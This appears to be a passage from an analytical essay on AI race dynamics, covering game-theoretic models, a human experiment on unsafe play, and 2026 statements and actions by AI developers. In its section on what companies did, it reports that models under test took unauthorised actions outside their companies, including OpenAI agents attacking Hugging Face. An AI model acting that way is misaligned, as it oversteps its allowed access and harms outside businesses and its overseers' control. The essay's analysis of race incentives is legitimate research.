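In this model the better team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners helps a state's chances more. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. A state that knows it is far behind may develop the technology safely, since cutting corners would not help it enough.

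Emery-Xu and colleagues take their examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the fact that the United States built many missiles does not show that it built them carelessly.

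*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that choose when to deploy a technology and can learn to make it safer by waiting. Unless it catches up, the state that is behind gambles on deploying early only if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. The owners of a bank with assets of 60 were in a similar position, because they gained nothing from a bet too small to make the bank solvent.

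The models also differ on how the number of rivals matters. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Polborn finds that two rivals can be the worst case, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors. He assumes that everyone's technology is in use at once and that the least restrained version sets the risk for all. Being more careful than the most reckless player therefore makes nobody safer, and in equilibrium everyone matches that player.

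### Whether a bigger catastrophe slows the race

Tan argues that developers won't slow down, however bad the possible catastrophe is. Suppose a rival will deploy its AI anyway, and the chance of ruin is 30 percent whoever goes first. A developer that holds back avoids none of the risk and loses the prize. Because ruin is equally likely under both choices, its severity doesn't affect which one is better. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint can last if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of coming first.

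If holding back would cut the chance of ruin from 30 to 10 percent, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model where two profit-maximising firms continuously choose how fast to advance and can see each other's choices. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the cautious equilibrium, the firm behind races while the leader eventually pauses. Racing is not a gamble for the firm behind, because only the most advanced AI creates risk.

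If the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they do better by keeping to its speed together than by racing together when

yearly risk of disaster from racing > (1 − *g*) × yearly profit growth from racing

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. The right-hand side is the growth they give up by slowing down. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and safety research moves at a quarter of top speed, the risk has to be above roughly 15 percent a year. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade is only about 1 percent a year, so these two firms would race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

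In all of these models, a developer can race without expecting ruin. Tan's developer would race even if it thought catastrophe unlikely. The fact that companies keep racing is therefore poor evidence that they are gambling for resurrection.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this setback, depending on the version of the game.

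The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most consistent was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker. In the full analysis, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for each player's first choice. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, that player was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead.

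The rules also gave losing players a reason to take risks, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment without risk. Limited liability puts the owners of a failing bank in much the same position, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people at the company in second place.

### What developers say

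Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

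Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that employees worried more the more senior they were.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a few days earlier that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also thought no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

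Some leading figures in AI are worried, but they put the chance of catastrophe far below certainty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios adds that people inside a lab may use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

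In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for building AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If Anthropic did not build AI, he argues, people would miss these benefits or authoritarian powers would control the technology. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and get other companies to compete on safety. Most of this argument is about potential gains. Only the point about authoritarian powers resembles the reasoning of a gambler for resurrection, who would stress the ruin that is otherwise coming.

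Nolan reports another reason, which is closer to a gamble. Both companies hope that more powerful models will find ways to make later ones safe, and Pachocki made this argument in the same post. If they are right, stopping would also halt the search for a solution. But Pachocki also wanted AI companies to slow down, both voluntarily and under binding rules, so he was not arguing that moving fast was the only way to avoid disaster.

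The most desperate reasoning came from a politician, the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Someone who means this literally considers a rival's win as bad as an AI disaster, which is an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### What companies have done

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after models being tested took unauthorised actions outside the companies. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that thought it had to win whatever the risk would probably have carried on. But attacks on other businesses can also lead to lawsuits and regulation, so both companies had reasons to pause that were unrelated to the risk of extinction.

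Both companies resumed development after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, and OpenAI rewrote its safety rules to include stronger monitoring and security. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model when she wrote in September.

Developers have also asked others to restrain them. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the US aviation regulator. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. In September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined him. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman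 of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk among his supporters.

A company that wanted everyone to slow down but was afraid to do so alone would make this request. A company might also make it to look responsible or, as some critics suspect, to keep out new competitors through regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI publicly asked for stricter measures than it would accept in law.

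On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers AI in general despite its name. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

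On December 3 the companies and the government set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. None of these dates has arrived, so the accord so far shows only what the companies were willing to promise.

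Auditors might make a slowdown easier to sustain if their findings are available to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose a safety level only once, more information usually does harm, as the table shows. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, can see a rival slow down and respond.

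### Why they continue

Profit is an obvious explanation. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Marks said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure, which he has seen from inside, and partly because they fear less responsible competitors. These reasons are hard to separate, because a company that slowed down alone would lose money and also hand the lead to the rivals it distrusts.

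Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe can still justify taking a risk if they believe others would do worse. Suppose two companies are racing, and a third thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if either of them finishes first but 20 percent if it does so itself. If joining gives it a one-in-three chance of being first, the average risk falls to about 27 percent. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and adds 5 percentage points to each figure, the average rises to about 32 percent, so joining increases the danger even if the third company is right that it is the most careful.

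Musk has given a different reason. He said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. This is fatalism rather than gambling for resurrection, because a gambler for resurrection takes a risk in the hope of preventing ruin, and Musk did not say that his joining would prevent anything.

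*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that explanations based on incentives contain some truth but are overdone. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary human failings. Founders tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and people get used to extreme risks if everyone around them does. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe is at least 10,000 times as high.

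They suspect that many executives do not really believe their own warnings. They point out that developers who say China would otherwise build superintelligence first did not give that reason when OpenAI began, and argue that anyone who sincerely feared both the dangers of superintelligence and China building it first would at least have suggested a treaty. That criticism was fair in 2025 but is weaker now that the heads of several companies have called for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic have backed a call for governments to coordinate one.

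Coxon contradicts the idea that the fear is for show. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press but "express fear privately". He worked at both companies, so his account of what people say there deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between what people say, what they think and what they actually expect to happen. Someone can admit in private to being frightened and still plan the next product launch as if nothing will go wrong.

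The evidence fits AI developers being confident in their own competence only if that confidence is relative to their rivals. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki says that nobody has solved the problem well enough. Neither sounds sure of success, but they may still think their own company is more likely to succeed than the others. The belief that rivals would do worse requires only this relative confidence.

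I think rivalry, together with the belief that others would do worse, best explains why companies ask for common limits and keep building without them. Profit probably matters too, and would produce much the same behaviour. People may be able to work calmly under such estimates because they believe them only shallowly, though that does not explain why Coxon left. None of these explanations requires developers to think catastrophe is nearly certain.

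### What nobody has measured

No study links a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to the risks it takes. Researchers could survey staff at each company and compare their estimates with the company's decisions to delay, test or cancel a model. The researchers would need the companies' cooperation, because outsiders seldom hear about a release that a company considered and dropped.

Such a survey would also miss people who had already left. If the most worried researchers resign, as Coxon did, the survey will understate how pessimistic the company's work has made people. The company might then seem to take large risks because its staff are calm, when its risks had driven the worried researchers away.

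Changes over time are a little more informative. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI companies needed to be more cautious, and he called for a slower pace. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the attack on Hugging Face, and Pachocki then called for a slower pace. In both cases caution increased with alarm, which is the opposite of what gambling for resurrection predicts. But the companies may have been responding to any of several other changes in the same months. The models became much more capable, both companies prepared to sell shares, and governments began to intervene. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline.
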